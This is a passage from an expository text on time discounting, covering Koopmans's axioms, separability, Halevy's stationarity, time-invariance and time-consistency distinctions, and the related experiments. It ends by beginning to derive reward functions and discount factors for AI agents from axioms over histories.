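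If every day had the same utility function, scaled by a weight D(t), two reward increases that add equal value on one day would add equal value on every day, because D(t) multiplies the value of every increase on a given day by the same number. That example violates this condition, since going from 0 to 1 adds as much value as going from 1 to 4 on the first day, but only a third as much on the second.

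Bleichrodt and colleagues found simple present-value conditions for the other two forms but no appealing one for the middle form, which includes hyperbolic discounting. Their condition for constant discounting is that the amount today that offsets an extra payment in t periods must equal the amount tomorrow that offsets the same payment in t + 1 periods, as long as the agent's other income on the relevant dates is the same.

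### Koopmans's axioms

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, worked with streams that never end. His postulates were continuity, sensitivity, stationarity, "the absence of intertemporal complementarity" and the existence of a best and a worst stream. In the 2008 version by Bleichrodt and colleagues, there are five axioms besides completeness, transitivity and a mild form of continuity:

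- Sensitivity: some change in the first reward makes a difference to the agent. An agent that cares only about the long-run average of its rewards violates this.
- Initial-tradeoff independence: the ranking of reward pairs for the first two periods doesn't depend on the rewards that both options share from the third period on.
- Stationarity: if two streams have the same first reward, dropping it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged.
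- Constant-equivalence: every stream is exactly as good as some stream that pays the same reward forever. With a discount factor of 0.9 and dollars at face value, $10 now and nothing afterward is as good as $1 in every period.
- Tail robustness: if a stream is better than receiving some reward β forever, it stays better when β replaces all its rewards after some sufficiently late date. The same holds with "worse" in place of "better".

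Together, these axioms hold exactly when the agent maximizes u(x1) + γu(x2) + γ²u(x3) + ..., with γ between 0 and 1 and u continuous and not constant.

Stationarity is a stronger condition here than it was for single dated rewards. If the common first reward is zero, the axiom implies, as before, that an empty period of delay doesn't change the agent's ranking. But it also covers every other common first reward, so it implies that the first reward has no effect on how the agent ranks what follows. Koopmans stated these two implications as separate postulates.

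Initial-tradeoff independence can be stated for only two periods because the stronger stationarity axiom extends it to later ones. Suppose the first and second periods are separable as a pair. Adding the same reward to the front of every stream turns them into the second and third periods, and by stationarity this pair is separable too. Repeating the step shows that every later pair of neighboring periods is separable. Because these pairs overlap, Gorman's result extends separability to all sets of periods, and an additive value exists.

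Under stationarity, moving every reward one period later leaves rankings unchanged, so V2, V3, V4, ... must represent the same preferences over the moved rewards as V1, V2, V3, ... did over the original ones. Additive values are unique up to their zero points and a common unit, so each function must be the same multiple of the one before it. If V1 is u and the multiple is γ, the period functions are u, γu, γ²u and so on.

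The axioms also imply that γ is below 1, so this need not be a separate assumption. Let R be the value of receiving the same reward forever. After the first period, the agent faces the same stream again, so R = u + γR. If γ were 1, u would have to be zero for every reward, which violates sensitivity. If γ were 2, R would equal −u. Suppose a day of cake is worth 1 and a day of bread 0. The agent would then value cake forever at −1, bread forever at 0, and T days of cake followed by bread forever at 2^T − 1, which is positive. It would prefer any finite number of days of cake followed by bread forever to bread forever, yet prefer bread forever to cake forever. Tail robustness rules this out. The argument depends on an infinite future, so with a fixed last period, γ could be 1 or more.

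### Why streams reveal the discount factor

Single dated rewards leave the discount factor open. Streams reveal it because they allow an observer to measure equal steps of utility.

Suppose an agent values streams at √x1 + 0.9√x2 + 0.81√x3, and an observer who doesn't know this wants to find γ. The observer can use a third-day reward of about 1.52 to mark equal steps in utility on the first day. If the agent has nothing else, this reward is as good as 1 on the first day. If the agent already has 1 on the first day, adding the third-day reward is as good as raising that 1 to 4. If it has 4, adding the reward is as good as raising the 4 to 9, and so on through 16 and 25 to 81 and 100. These amounts are equal steps apart in utility, with 81 at the ninth step and 100 at the tenth. The agent is also indifferent between 81 on the first day and 100 on the second, so ten steps on the second day are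 worth nine on the first, and γ is 0.9.

A second agent counts dollars at face value and has a γ of 0.81. It agrees with the first agent about every pair of dated rewards, including being indifferent between $81 today and $100 tomorrow. But its equal steps are evenly spaced in dollars. If each step is $10, then $100 tomorrow is ten steps and $81 today is 8.1 steps, and dividing 8.1 by 10 gives the correct γ of 0.81.

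### Infinite streams and bounded utility

Koopmans required that there be a best and a worst stream, which limits how high utility can go. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that dropping this requirement would not have removed the limit, because he also assumed that the agent ranks every infinite stream and that the values of these streams fill an interval.

Suppose that more is always better and that some streams have an infinite discounted sum. For example, if γ is 0.5 and dollars count at face value, the stream 1, 2, 4, 8, ... has an infinite sum because each reward contributes 1. Such streams must rank above all those with finite sums. No finite-sum stream is best, because raising its first reward slightly improves it and keeps the sum finite, and no infinite-sum stream is worst, because lowering a positive reward slightly makes it worse and keeps the sum infinite. The values of the streams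 would then split into a lower part with no maximum and an upper part with no minimum, which is impossible if they form an interval. So no stream can have an infinite sum. If utility were unbounded, however, a stream whose rewards grew fast enough would have one. Utility must therefore be bounded, which rules out even u(x) = x.

Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent to rank only some streams. Constant-equivalence and tail robustness pick out the streams with a finite discounted sum using only preferences, so the theorem does not have to assume the γ and u it is supposed to derive. If γ is 0.9 and utility equals the dollar amount, a stream that starts at $1 and grows by 10 percent per period is included, because each discounted term is 0.99 times the last and the sum is 100. At 12 percent growth, the discounted terms increase and the sum is infinite, so the stream is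 excluded.

### An agent with a target

Consider an agent whose task is to bring the total of its rewards over three days as close to 10 as possible.

| Stream | Total | Distance from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0) | 6 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 4 | 6 |
| (6, 0, 8) | 14 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 8) | 12 | 2 |

The agent prefers (6, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 0), but (2, 2, 8) to (6, 0, 8). Both options in each pair give the same reward on the third day, so the agent violates initial-tradeoff independence. No additive value can represent its choices, because the first would require V1(6) + V2(0) to be greater than V1(2) + V2(2), and the second would require the reverse. The agent's preferences are nevertheless complete, transitive and continuous, and its goal is easy to understand.

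Many tests would miss the violation, because the agent behaves exactly like one that adds up its rewards without discounting as long as no option takes the total above 10. When offered single dated rewards, it ignores the delay, so it satisfies stationarity for dated rewards. It violates Koopmans's stronger version because it prefers (8, 2, 2) to (8, 6, 0) but would prefer (6, 0) to (2, 2) if the common 8 were dropped. An agent that keeps a running total can pursue the target with ordinary rewards, as a later section explains.

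### Should preferences be separable?

The main argument for separability is that it simplifies planning. Suppose an agent chooses between two rewards on each of 30 days, and no choice affects which rewards are available later. If its value is additive, it can make 30 separate comparisons. If its preferences can depend on any combination of rewards, it may have to compare 2^30 complete plans, or about 1.07 billion. Separability also lets an agent ignore its past rewards when it plans, since they are the same in all its remaining options.

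This is a reason to want separable preferences, but it doesn't show that other preferences are mistaken. Someone with a beach holiday booked for next month may reasonably prefer the mountains this month, and would choose differently if next month's trip were to the mountains. Koopmans's phrase for the axiom refers to what it excludes, the possibility that consumption in one period complements or replaces consumption in another.

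Habits cause similar violations. Suppose a person's habit is half of the previous day's consumption, starting at zero, and their satisfaction each day is the square root of consumption minus habit, taken together. After consuming nothing on the first day, they prefer 5 and then 10 on the next two days to 8 on both, because total satisfaction over those two days is 4.97 rather than 4.83. After consuming 8 on the first day, they prefer 8 on both, by 4 to 3.74, because a drop to 5 would be unpleasant. The preference is separable only if satisfaction rises in direct proportion to consumption above habit, because the total is then 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + x3.

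One reply is to define each day's reward as the satisfaction itself, which makes adding up rewards correct by definition. But a day's reward then no longer depends only on what happens that day, and the axiom no longer restricts how the person ranks streams of consumption. Economists have instead tried to model the links between periods. *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* (Crawford and Polisson, 2013) compares what habit and anticipation imply for observable choices, without assuming a particular utility function. *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves* (Cosaert and Potoms, 2024) includes the pleasures of looking forward and back in its model, and applies the model to quarterly spending by Spanish households.

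How strong these objections are depends on what a period represents. HET Website presents Koopmans's axioms as conditions on a social planner, with each period a different generation. A generation doesn't carry over its parents' habits the way a person carries over yesterday's. But a planner who wants each generation to do better than the last still violates separability, because how much one generation should receive depends on what the others get.

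Blavatskyy (2016) objects in *A Monotone Model of Intertemporal Choice* that additive models with diminishing returns can favor splitting a payment of money and delaying part of it. With amounts in millions, a square-root utility function and a weight of 0.9 on tomorrow, $2 million today is worth 1.41, while $1 million today and another $1 million tomorrow are worth 1.9. He conjectures that very few people would choose the split payment. In his alternative model, the agent values each payment by how much it adds to the utility of the running total, and discounts that increase. The split payment is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.41, or 1.37, so the agent takes the $2 million. For single dated rewards, this model gives the same values as ordinary discounted utility, so the two can differ only on streams.

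Blavatskyy's objection is convincing for payments that people can save, since anyone with $2 million today can put half aside until tomorrow. It is much weaker for rewards that people consume as soon as they receive them, because most people would rather have one dinner tonight and one tomorrow than two tonight.

Bleichrodt and colleagues (2015) call separability "arguably the most questionable assumption of most intertemporal choice models". The 2008 paper by Bleichrodt and colleagues describes Koopmans's axioms as exceptionally appealing and stationarity as the most important of them in empirical work. Koopmans's stationarity, as restated in 2008, already contains a good deal of separability, which makes the two judgments easier to reconcile. An agent can violate stationarity because its discount rate changes or because its past rewards affect its present tastes.

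### Separability in people's choices

*Intertemporal Consumption with Risk* (Lanier, Miao and colleagues, 2018) tested separability with 103 undergraduates at the National University of Singapore. In each of 41 rounds, a student divided 100 tokens among four assets. Each asset paid on one date, either one week or nine weeks later, and only if a coin landed on a particular side. Asset prices changed from round to round. At the end, the experimenters paid each student for one randomly selected round, at 0.20 Singapore dollars per token, with checks that could not be cashed before the due date.

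The standard model for such choices is discounted expected utility, which averages the discounted sum of utilities over the possible outcomes. It implies separability across time, which means that the ranking of gambles that pay in one week doesn't depend on the gamble that pays in nine weeks. It also implies separability across states, which means that the ranking of payment streams received if a coin lands heads doesn't depend on the stream received if it lands tails.

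Without assuming a particular utility function, Lanier and colleagues looked for cycles in each student's choices that no utility function of the required kind could produce. They counted a student as consistent if the choices involved wasting no more than 5 percent of a budget. By this standard, 93 of the 103 students acted as if they were maximizing some utility function. Separability across states fitted 78 students, while separability across time fitted only 31. Fifty-one students satisfied only separability across states, and four satisfied only separability across time. Simulated subjects who chose at random almost never passed even weaker versions of these tests, so the high pass rate for states is not a sign that the test is too easy.

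In a revised draft, Lanier and colleagues trace the failure to the way people combine risks. For example, one gamble pays $1 on both dates if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Another pays $1 on the first date for heads and $1 on the second date for tails. Under discounted expected utility, a person is indifferent between them, because both gambles give the same chance of a payment on each date. The choices of only 23 students were consistent with such indifference in general, while those of 78 were consistent with never preferring the gamble that concentrates its good payments in one outcome, and those of 27 with never preferring the gamble that spreads them.

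This is strong evidence against discounted expected utility, but weaker evidence about streams without risk. Suppose someone values a gamble by adding up the payments in each outcome, taking the square root of each total and averaging over the outcomes. The concentrated gamble is then worth half of √2, or 0.71, and the spread one is worth 1. This person violates separability across time in the experiment, yet ranks riskless streams by a plain sum. Many of the students may be similar. In the revised draft, a model with an additive discounted value within each outcome and a specific family of utility functions fitted 48 percent of them at the same standard. Lanier and colleagues also cite an experiment by James Andreoni and coauthors in which a later lottery did not affect people's preferences about an earlier one when the two were independent. In the published version, Lanier and colleagues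 (2024) conclude that utility is not additive across both states and time. A direct test of Debreu's condition for three or more periods would need guaranteed payments on at least three dates.

Other experiments have used payments without risk. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (Wang, 2026) illustrates their findings with a person who is indifferent between £75 today and £100 in 52 weeks. Marc Scholten and Daniel Read found in 2014 that adding a tiny later payment to the first option, such as £3 in 52 weeks, makes people more likely to choose the £100. Jiang and coauthors found in 2017 that adding a tiny later payment to the second option, such as £3 in 53 weeks, makes people more likely to choose the £75.

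No additive value in which more money is better can explain this, since the extra £3 must make an option more attractive. Wang's explanation is that people have a limited amount of attention to divide among the periods of a stream, and that larger rewards attract more of it. The weight on the reward in period t is

w(t) = d(t)e^(u(x)/λ) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all periods

Here x is the reward in period t, d(t) is the discount weight the person starts with, and λ measures how hard it is to shift attention. The weights always add up to 1, so the value of a stream is a weighted average of the utilities of its rewards. If each pound counts as one unit of utility, £75 today on its own has a weight of 1 and a value of 75. With the 52 weeks treated as a single period, λ set to 50 and both starting weights set to 1, adding the £3 reduces the weight on the £75 to 0.81 and the value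 of the stream to about 61.

Wang's model violates separability because each weight depends on all the rewards in the stream. It also implies that a person who sees £75 alone and £75 plus a later £3 side by side would choose the £75 alone, which is hard to believe. Participants in the experiments compared each option with the £100, so their choices could instead reflect how the options were described.

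The hidden-zero effect, which Wang also discusses, supports that interpretation. Someone who is indifferent between £100 today and £120 in 25 weeks tends to prefer the £120 when the first option is described as "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks". Adding "£0 today" to the description of the £120 has no such effect. The rewards are identical in both versions, so no value function defined on reward streams, additive or not, can explain the change. Wang's model can explain it, because it lets the description determine how many periods a person considers. The tiny-reward effect may have the same cause, since the extra £3 also draws attention to a later date. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by stating every option's payment on every date, including zeros, and then changing only the amounts.

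## Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

An agent can add up discounted rewards as Debreu's theorem describes and still abandon its plans as time passes. The axioms in the previous sections do not rule this out, because they concern preferences at a single moment of choice. To compare a plan with what the agent later does, we need the preferences it holds on at least two dates.

### Three properties

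Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that economists often run together. Let (x, t) now stand for a reward of x on calendar day t, and consider three statements about an agent:

- Near choice: on day s, (x, s + a) ~ (y, s + b).
- Advance choice: on day s, (x, s + k + a) ~ (y, s + k + b).
- Final choice: on day s + k, (x, s + k + a) ~ (y, s + k + b).

The amounts and the gap between the rewards are the same throughout. The advance choice differs from the near choice because both rewards come k days later. The final choice is between the same rewards as the advance choice, but the agent makes it k days later. The properties are:

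- Stationarity: the near statement is true exactly when the advance statement is true.
- Time invariance: the near statement is true exactly when the final statement is true.
- Time consistency: the advance statement is true exactly when the final statement is true.

Each property must hold for all amounts, dates and delays, and any two of them imply the third. Suppose an agent is stationary and time invariant. Stationarity means that the advance statement is true exactly when the near statement is, and time invariance means that the near statement is true exactly when the final statement is. So the advance statement is true exactly when the final statement is, which is time consistency. The same reasoning proves the other two cases, so no agent can violate just one of the properties.

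### Agents with only one of the properties

An agent can have any one of these three properties without the other two. The table shows how four agents choose between a reward of 10 on one day and a reward of 15 on the next. All four count rewards at face value.

| Agent | Near choice: on day 0, between days 0 and 1 | Advance choice: on day 0, between days 10 and 11 | Final choice: on day 10, between days 10 and 11 | Properties |
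|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, gamma 0.7 | 15 | 15 | 15 | All three |
| Hyperbolic, weight 1/(1 + delay) | 10 | 15 | 10 | Time invariance only |
| Calendar weights, 1/(1 + calendar day) | 10 | 15 | 15 | Time consistency only |
| Exponential, gamma 0.7 on day 0 and 0.6 on day 10 | 15 | 15 | 10 | Stationarity only |

The hyperbolic agent takes 10 now because 15 tomorrow is worth only 7.5 to it. If the same rewards are due on days 10 and 11 instead, it values them today at 10/11 (about 0.91) and 15/12 (1.25), so it plans to wait for the 15. When day 10 arrives, the values are again 10 and 7.5, and it takes the 10.

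The agent with calendar weights makes the same choices on day 0, so no observer could tell the two agents apart that day. But its weights are attached to calendar dates, so on day 10 it still compares 0.91 with 1.25 and waits as planned.

Both agents have additively separable preferences on every day of choice. For example, a shared reward of 6 on day 5 adds 6/6 = 1 to the hyperbolic agent's value for each option in the advance choice, raising the values from 0.91 and 1.25 to 1.91 and 2.25. The hyperbolic agent's preference reversal is therefore not evidence against separability.

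An agent can also violate separability without reversing a plan. For example, the agent in the previous section wants its rewards over three days to total 10. If it receives 6 on the first day, it wants 4 more over the next two, as it planned.

*Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) extends the three properties from dated rewards to whole streams, where any two still imply the third. For streams, time invariance implies that past rewards don't affect how an agent ranks future ones. The agent with a target violates this, because it wants 10 more if it has received nothing and 4 more if it has received 6. Millner and Heal also quote a 1964 warning by Koopmans and coauthors that stationarity does not imply that next period's preferences will match today's.

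### Falling discount rates without reversals

Millner and Heal use these distinctions to correct a claim by the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv that when members of a group have different discount factors, the group's choices must be time inconsistent unless one member dictates them.

Suppose two people with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 share all rewards and give their two valuations equal weight. The group's weight for a delay of t periods is (0.9^t + 0.5^t)/2, which is 0.7 for one period and 0.53 for two. The group values a reward of 10 in one period at 7 and a reward of 13.5 in two periods at 7.16, so it plans to wait for the 13.5. One period later, the 13.5 is one period away and worth 0.7 × 13.5 = 9.45, so the group takes the 10 instead. The group reverses its plan even though neither member's preference has changed.

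The group can avoid this by changing its members' weights. Millner and Heal prove that the group's preferences are time consistent if and only if, each period, it multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor and rescales the weights to add up to 1. After one period, the patient member's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.643. The group then values 13.5 a period away at 10.22 and keeps to its plan. But after ten periods, the patient member has more than 99 percent of the weight. With constant weights, the group's preferences would be time invariant and the members would have equal weight on every date, but the group could reverse its plans. Millner and Heal point out that the members' preferences don't determine which arrangement is better, because each member is both time consistent and time invariant.

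The same arithmetic applies to one person who is unsure about a risk. Suppose a promised reward survives each period with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.5, and the person considers the two equally likely. The chance that the reward survives t periods is again (0.9^t + 0.5^t)/2. If the reward is still available after one period, Bayes's rule raises the probability that the survival rate is 0.9 from 0.5 to 0.643. The group kept to its plan by using these same weights. A person who cares only about the chance of being paid can therefore have a falling discount rate and violate both stationarity and time invariance without ever reversing a plan.

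### Halevy's experiment

In most experiments on discounting, participants answer all the questions on one day, so the experiments can test stationarity but not time invariance or time consistency. Halevy questioned participants again weeks later. They were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, who attended weekly tutorials and could collect delayed payments there without extra effort.

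Each student filled in four lists of choices between a sooner payment and one a week later. The sooner payment was $10 or $100, and it came either immediately or in four weeks. The later payment ranged from $9.90 to $11 in steps of 10 cents, or from $99 to $110 in steps of $1. Each list showed the smallest later payment for which the student would wait. Four weeks later, the students chose again between an immediate payment and one a week later. Halevy then had three such amounts for each student and payment size, from the near, advance and final choices.

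A coin toss determined whether the advance choice or the final choice counted for payment. Students could have hedged by answering both lists alike, which would have made them look time consistent. In a second experiment, with a five-week gap, Halevy told students only that there would be a second part. The payment for weeks 5 and 6 depended only on their final choices. The analysis covered 117 students in the first experiment and 59 in the second, after exclusions mostly of students who missed the second part or switched back and forth within a list.

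The table shows the results for the $100 lists. In the last two columns, amounts count as equal if they differ by no more than $1.

| Properties satisfied | First experiment, exact | Second experiment, exact | First experiment, within $1 | Second experiment, within $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) | 56 (48%) | 27 (46%) |
| Time invariance only | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) | 11 (9%) | 7 (12%) |
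| Stationarity only | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) | 24 (21%) | 10 (17%) |
| Time consistency only | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) | 14 (12%) | 6 (10%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) | 12 (10%) | 9 (15%) |

By the exact standard, 48 percent of the students in the first experiment and 42 percent in the second were time consistent. Hedging therefore can't explain most of the consistency in the first experiment. Only three students in the first experiment and five in the second behaved like the hyperbolic agent, with time-invariant preferences and extra impatience about immediate payments.

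A one-day experiment would have misclassified many of the other students. In the first experiment, 25 of the 61 time-inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so their answers on the first day gave no sign of inconsistency. Another 15 students violated stationarity but later chose as they had planned.

The exact shares depend on small differences, because a slip of $1 on one list can move a student from the first row to another. But time invariance also failed on average. On the first day, students in the first experiment required $103.68 to wait a week instead of taking $100. Four weeks later, they required $104.92 for the same wait.

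Halevy suggests two reasons. A student who doubts that the experimenter will pay may become more willing to wait once the payment has proved reliable, like the person with the uncertain reward above. A student who runs short of cash may become less willing to wait. In the first experiment, 25 students refused to wait even for $110 on at least one of the lists that offered $100 immediately, and only four of them were time invariant.

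*The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (Callender 2021) cites a field experiment in rural Nigeria by Wendy Janssens and coauthors that had similar results. 43.4 percent of participants were time inconsistent, but only about half of those also violated stationarity. Participants who were inconsistent but stationary tended to be short of cash. Neither experiment supports the common practice of inferring time inconsistency from a declining discount rate.

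### Strotz's argument for exponential discounting

The view that a rational agent must discount exponentially owes much to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955). Strotz considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and can revise the plan later.

For example, suppose the person has 110 units to consume over three days, and each day's utility is the logarithm of that day's consumption. The best plan divides the stock in proportion to the days' weights. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is 60, 30 and 20. On the second day, 50 units are left, and the remaining days now have weights of 1 and 1/2. The best division is now 33.3 and 16.7, so the person consumes more that day than planned, although nothing unexpected has happened.

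The agent keeps to the plan only if the relative weight of the second and third days stays the same. On the first day, the ratio of those weights is D(1)/D(2), and on the second day it is D(0)/D(1). If these ratios are equal, and the same holds for every later pair of days, each weight is a fixed multiple of the one before, so D is exponential.

This proof assumes that D depends only on the delay. Strotz gives the example of looking forward to champagne on September 26. If the date matters because it is his birthday, the weight he gives it does not change as the day approaches. He puts such effects into the utility function, where they cause no inconsistency. Callender notes that many later writers reported the theorem as a proof that only exponential discounters are time consistent. The agent with calendar weights is a counterexample to that claim.

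Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose best plan keeps changing, as long as the person takes future changes into account. One way is to make a binding commitment, as Strotz did when he chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though he could have earned interest on the earlier payments. The other is to choose the best plan among those one will actually follow. Strotz calls people who do neither "spendthrifts".

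### Exploiting an agent that changes its mind

Later writers drew a stronger conclusion from Strotz's result, that an agent with non-exponential discounting will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose the hyperbolic agent has a claim to 10 on day 10. On day 0, a trader offers to exchange the claim for 15 on day 11, for a fee of 0.3. The agent accepts, because the exchange raises the value of its claim from 0.91 to 1.25. On day 10, the trader offers an immediate 10 in exchange for the 15, for a fee of 2. The agent accepts, because it values 15 tomorrow at only 7.5, less than the 8 it would have after the fee. It ends up with the 10 it would have had anyway, minus 2.3 in fees.

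This requires the agent to change its mind, which a violation of stationarity doesn't guarantee. The agent with calendar weights would accept the first trade, refuse the second and collect 15 on day 11. But a non-stationary agent that is also time invariant must be time inconsistent.

The agent must also fail to foresee its reversal. If it knew on day 0 that it would accept the second trade, it would expect the first trade to cost 0.3 today and leave it with 8 on day 10, so it would keep its original claim.

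Finally, exploiting the agent requires a trader who knows when it will change its mind and at what prices. Callender argues that people seldom meet such traders and may reasonably assume that they won't. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a longer draft of a later paper by Callender, compares someone who always discounts at 5 percent per period with someone who does the same except in one period, when the rate is 4.99 percent. In principle, a trader could exploit the second person, but that person has little reason to worry. How much an agent could lose depends on the size of its reversals, its foresight and whom it trades with, as well as on the form of its discount function.

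### Temporal neutrality

Another argument for exponential discounting relies on the idea that a mere date is no reason to value something more or less. Callender combines this idea with the threat of exploitation to make the best case he can for the exponential standard, before rejecting it. The threat of exploitation supports time consistency, and the idea about dates supports time invariance. Together, these two properties imply stationarity, which implies exponential discounting when combined with Fishburn and Rubinstein's other axioms.

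In *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, Callender (2023) derives time consistency and time invariance from temporal neutrality, the view that the timing of benefits and harms within a life does not matter in itself. Timing can mean position relative to the present, such as "tomorrow", or position on the calendar, such as "May 4". If position relative to the present doesn't matter, an agent has no reason to change its ranking of two outcomes as they draw nearer, so it should be time consistent. The agent should also be time invariant if position on the calendar doesn't matter.

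The derivation is valid, but neutrality also seems to rule out exponential discounting at a positive rate. An exponential discounter with a gamma of 0.9 values a reward tomorrow less than the same reward today merely because it comes later. Someone who thought timing unimportant would not discount at all. Callender formulates a stricter version of neutrality with this consequence, and Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, defends zero discounting as the standard of rationality. Supporters of exponential discounting at a positive rate need to explain why the gap between two rewards should matter when their distance from the present should not.

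Callender also objects to both properties. Time consistency requires people to keep their earlier preferences even when their tastes or information change. For example, it would be odd to buy a bright orange car because one wanted it ten years ago. One reply is that only a person's ultimate preferences must stay the same, such as a preference for whichever flavor of ice cream they most enjoy. But then almost any sequence of choices could fit the standard, and experiments could no longer show that people violate it.

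Callender objects to time invariance because the passage of time always comes with other changes, such as aging and the approach of death. If we remove all of these, he argues, moving events to a different date amounts to renaming the dates, which trivially shouldn't matter. If we leave them in, people have good reasons to care when things happen. Smartt (2023) replies in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting* that the principle against arbitrary preferences isn't limited to preferences about time alone.

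Callender concludes that non-exponential discounting is often rational, especially for people who face high mortality, scarce meals or unsafe housing. His case is strongest when the discount rate reflects real dangers. As the example of the uncertain reward showed, someone who learns about a danger as time passes can have a falling discount rate and still be time consistent. This justifies violations of stationarity and time invariance, but not the behavior of the hyperbolic agent, which reverses its plan even though it has learned nothing and its circumstances haven't changed. Callender accepts that exponential discounting can be the right standard when little else changes, as when someone sets an alarm at night for work the next morning.

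### Wine on alternate days

Stationarity is hard to defend even for an agent with stable tastes. Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, describes someone who enjoys an occasional glass of wine but doesn't want one every day. This person had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow and will have a glass in nine days. They prefer having wine today to having none, but for ten days from now they prefer none. This violates stationarity, but they are time consistent because they still prefer no wine when the tenth day comes. Callender gives a similar example of someone who never wants fish twice in a row.

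Halevy's proof implies that the wine drinker must violate time invariance. They do, because they want wine today but ten days later don't want wine "today". Schwarz thinks this violation is spurious, because the person's tastes are the same on both days and the only difference is the wine they had the day before. On this view, Halevy's version of time invariance assumes separability across time, because it compares dated rewards without specifying what else the person receives. Halevy states in a footnote that the paper does not impose separability.

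The two positions are compatible if we specify what stays the same when the day of choice changes. Halevy's proof is correct for any preferences between dated rewards, whatever their source. Schwarz's point is about how to interpret a violation. Suppose we redefine time invariance so that the whole sequence of past and future wine shifts with the day of choice. Under this definition, the wine drinker is time invariant and time consistent but not stationary, so two of the properties no longer imply the third. Similarly, students whose bank balance changed between Halevy's two sessions may have had the same attitude to delay throughout and still count as violating time invariance.

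### Fixed discount rates and changing tastes

Governments face a version of this problem, because ministers with different values replace one another while the official discount rates stay in force. Webb (2026) reports in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility* that the US government recommends a constant 2 percent a year. The British government uses 3.5 percent for delays of up to 30 years, 3 percent for 31 to 75 years and 2.5 percent after that. Webb asks what principle could justify a fixed schedule of rates when the utility function changes.

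Webb's answer depends on what he calls a time tradeoff, a way to compare the weights of two time intervals without knowing the utility function. The comparison starts with two streams that the decision maker finds equally good. One provides some outcome during the first interval, and the other provides the same outcome during the second. A better outcome then replaces the original one in both streams. If the decision maker prefers the first improved stream, the first interval has more weight.

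Webb proposes a principle called time tradeoff invariance. If two time intervals have equal weight, they must still have equal weight after the decision date and both intervals move later by the same amount, even if the decision maker now ranks outcomes differently. Webb proves that a decision maker satisfies this principle and some basic axioms exactly when they apply one discount function, based on delay, to whatever utility function they have at the time.

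The discount function can still be hyperbolic. With weights of 1/(1 + delay in days), days 10 and 11 have a combined weight of 0.17 on day 0, and days 12 to 14 have 0.22. On day 10, days 20 and 21 and days 22 to 24 have these same combined weights, as time tradeoff invariance requires. But days 10 and 11 now have a combined weight of 1.5, and days 12 to 14 have 0.78, so the order of these two intervals has reversed.

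A second principle, time tradeoff consistency, rules this out. If two intervals have equal weight on one date, they must have equal weight on later dates. Webb proves that adding this principle makes discounting exponential, though the utility function can still change. Also requiring ordinary time invariance keeps the utility function the same.

Time tradeoff consistency answers part of Callender's objection about changing tastes. A minister who cares more about parks than a predecessor did may rightly cancel the predecessor's road. This violates ordinary time consistency but not time tradeoff consistency, which requires only that the passage of time doesn't change the relative weights of future years.

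The British schedule violates time tradeoff consistency. Suppose the government compares a benefit of £100 million in 40 years with one of £103.2 million in 41 years. The rate for the extra year is 3 percent, so the later benefit is worth slightly more. After 12 years, the benefits are 28 and 29 years away and the rate for the extra year is 3.5 percent, so the earlier one is worth more. A government that keeps using the same schedule will reverse its choice even if it values the benefits as before. Webb's theorems identify the principle that separates the British schedule from the American one, but they don't independently justify it. A government whose falling rates reflect uncertainty about future growth could instead revise them as it learns more, but it would then give up the fixed schedule that Webb's first principle was meant to justify.

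## From consistent preferences to a reward function and a discount factor

So far we have taken rewards as given and asked how an agent weighs them against each other. But the designer of an AI agent often starts with a goal and no rewards. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. To judge this hypothesis, we need to know which preferences over histories a reward function can represent.

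### Expected utility over histories

The agent ranks lotteries over finite histories, in which each step is an observation followed by an action. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, and the other two concern probabilities:

- Independence: the agent prefers lottery A to lottery B exactly when it prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C. This holds for any C and for any bias of the coin that leaves A and B some chance.
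- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some coin toss between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate the independence axiom with food. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.

The utility function u whose expected value such an agent maximizes is unique apart from its zero and unit. A ranking without risk leaves much more freedom in choosing u. For example, in the section on two-part comparisons, replacing the value U = x + y + xy with log(1 + U) made it additive without changing the ranking of streams. But the two functions rank lotteries differently. An agent that maximizes expected U prefers an even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0), with an expected U of 1.5, to an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1), with an expected U of 1. If its utility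 function is log(1 + U) instead, the agent is indifferent between the two lotteries.

The four axioms are enough to define a reward for each step. Bowling and colleagues point out that this reward can be defined as the change in utility when the step is added to the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on every earlier step, so calculating it may require remembering all of them. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, requires another axiom.

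### The memoryless axiom

In this section, t stands for a step instead of a date, and t·h is the history that starts with t and continues with h. The lottery t·A is A with t placed in front of every history in it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose an axiom they call memorylessness, under which the agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when it likes t·A at least as much as t·B. The axiom resembles Koopmans's stationarity but applies to lotteries.

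The reward function and the discount factor follow in four steps:

1. The expected-utility axioms provide a utility function u. Set its zero so that the empty history has utility 0.
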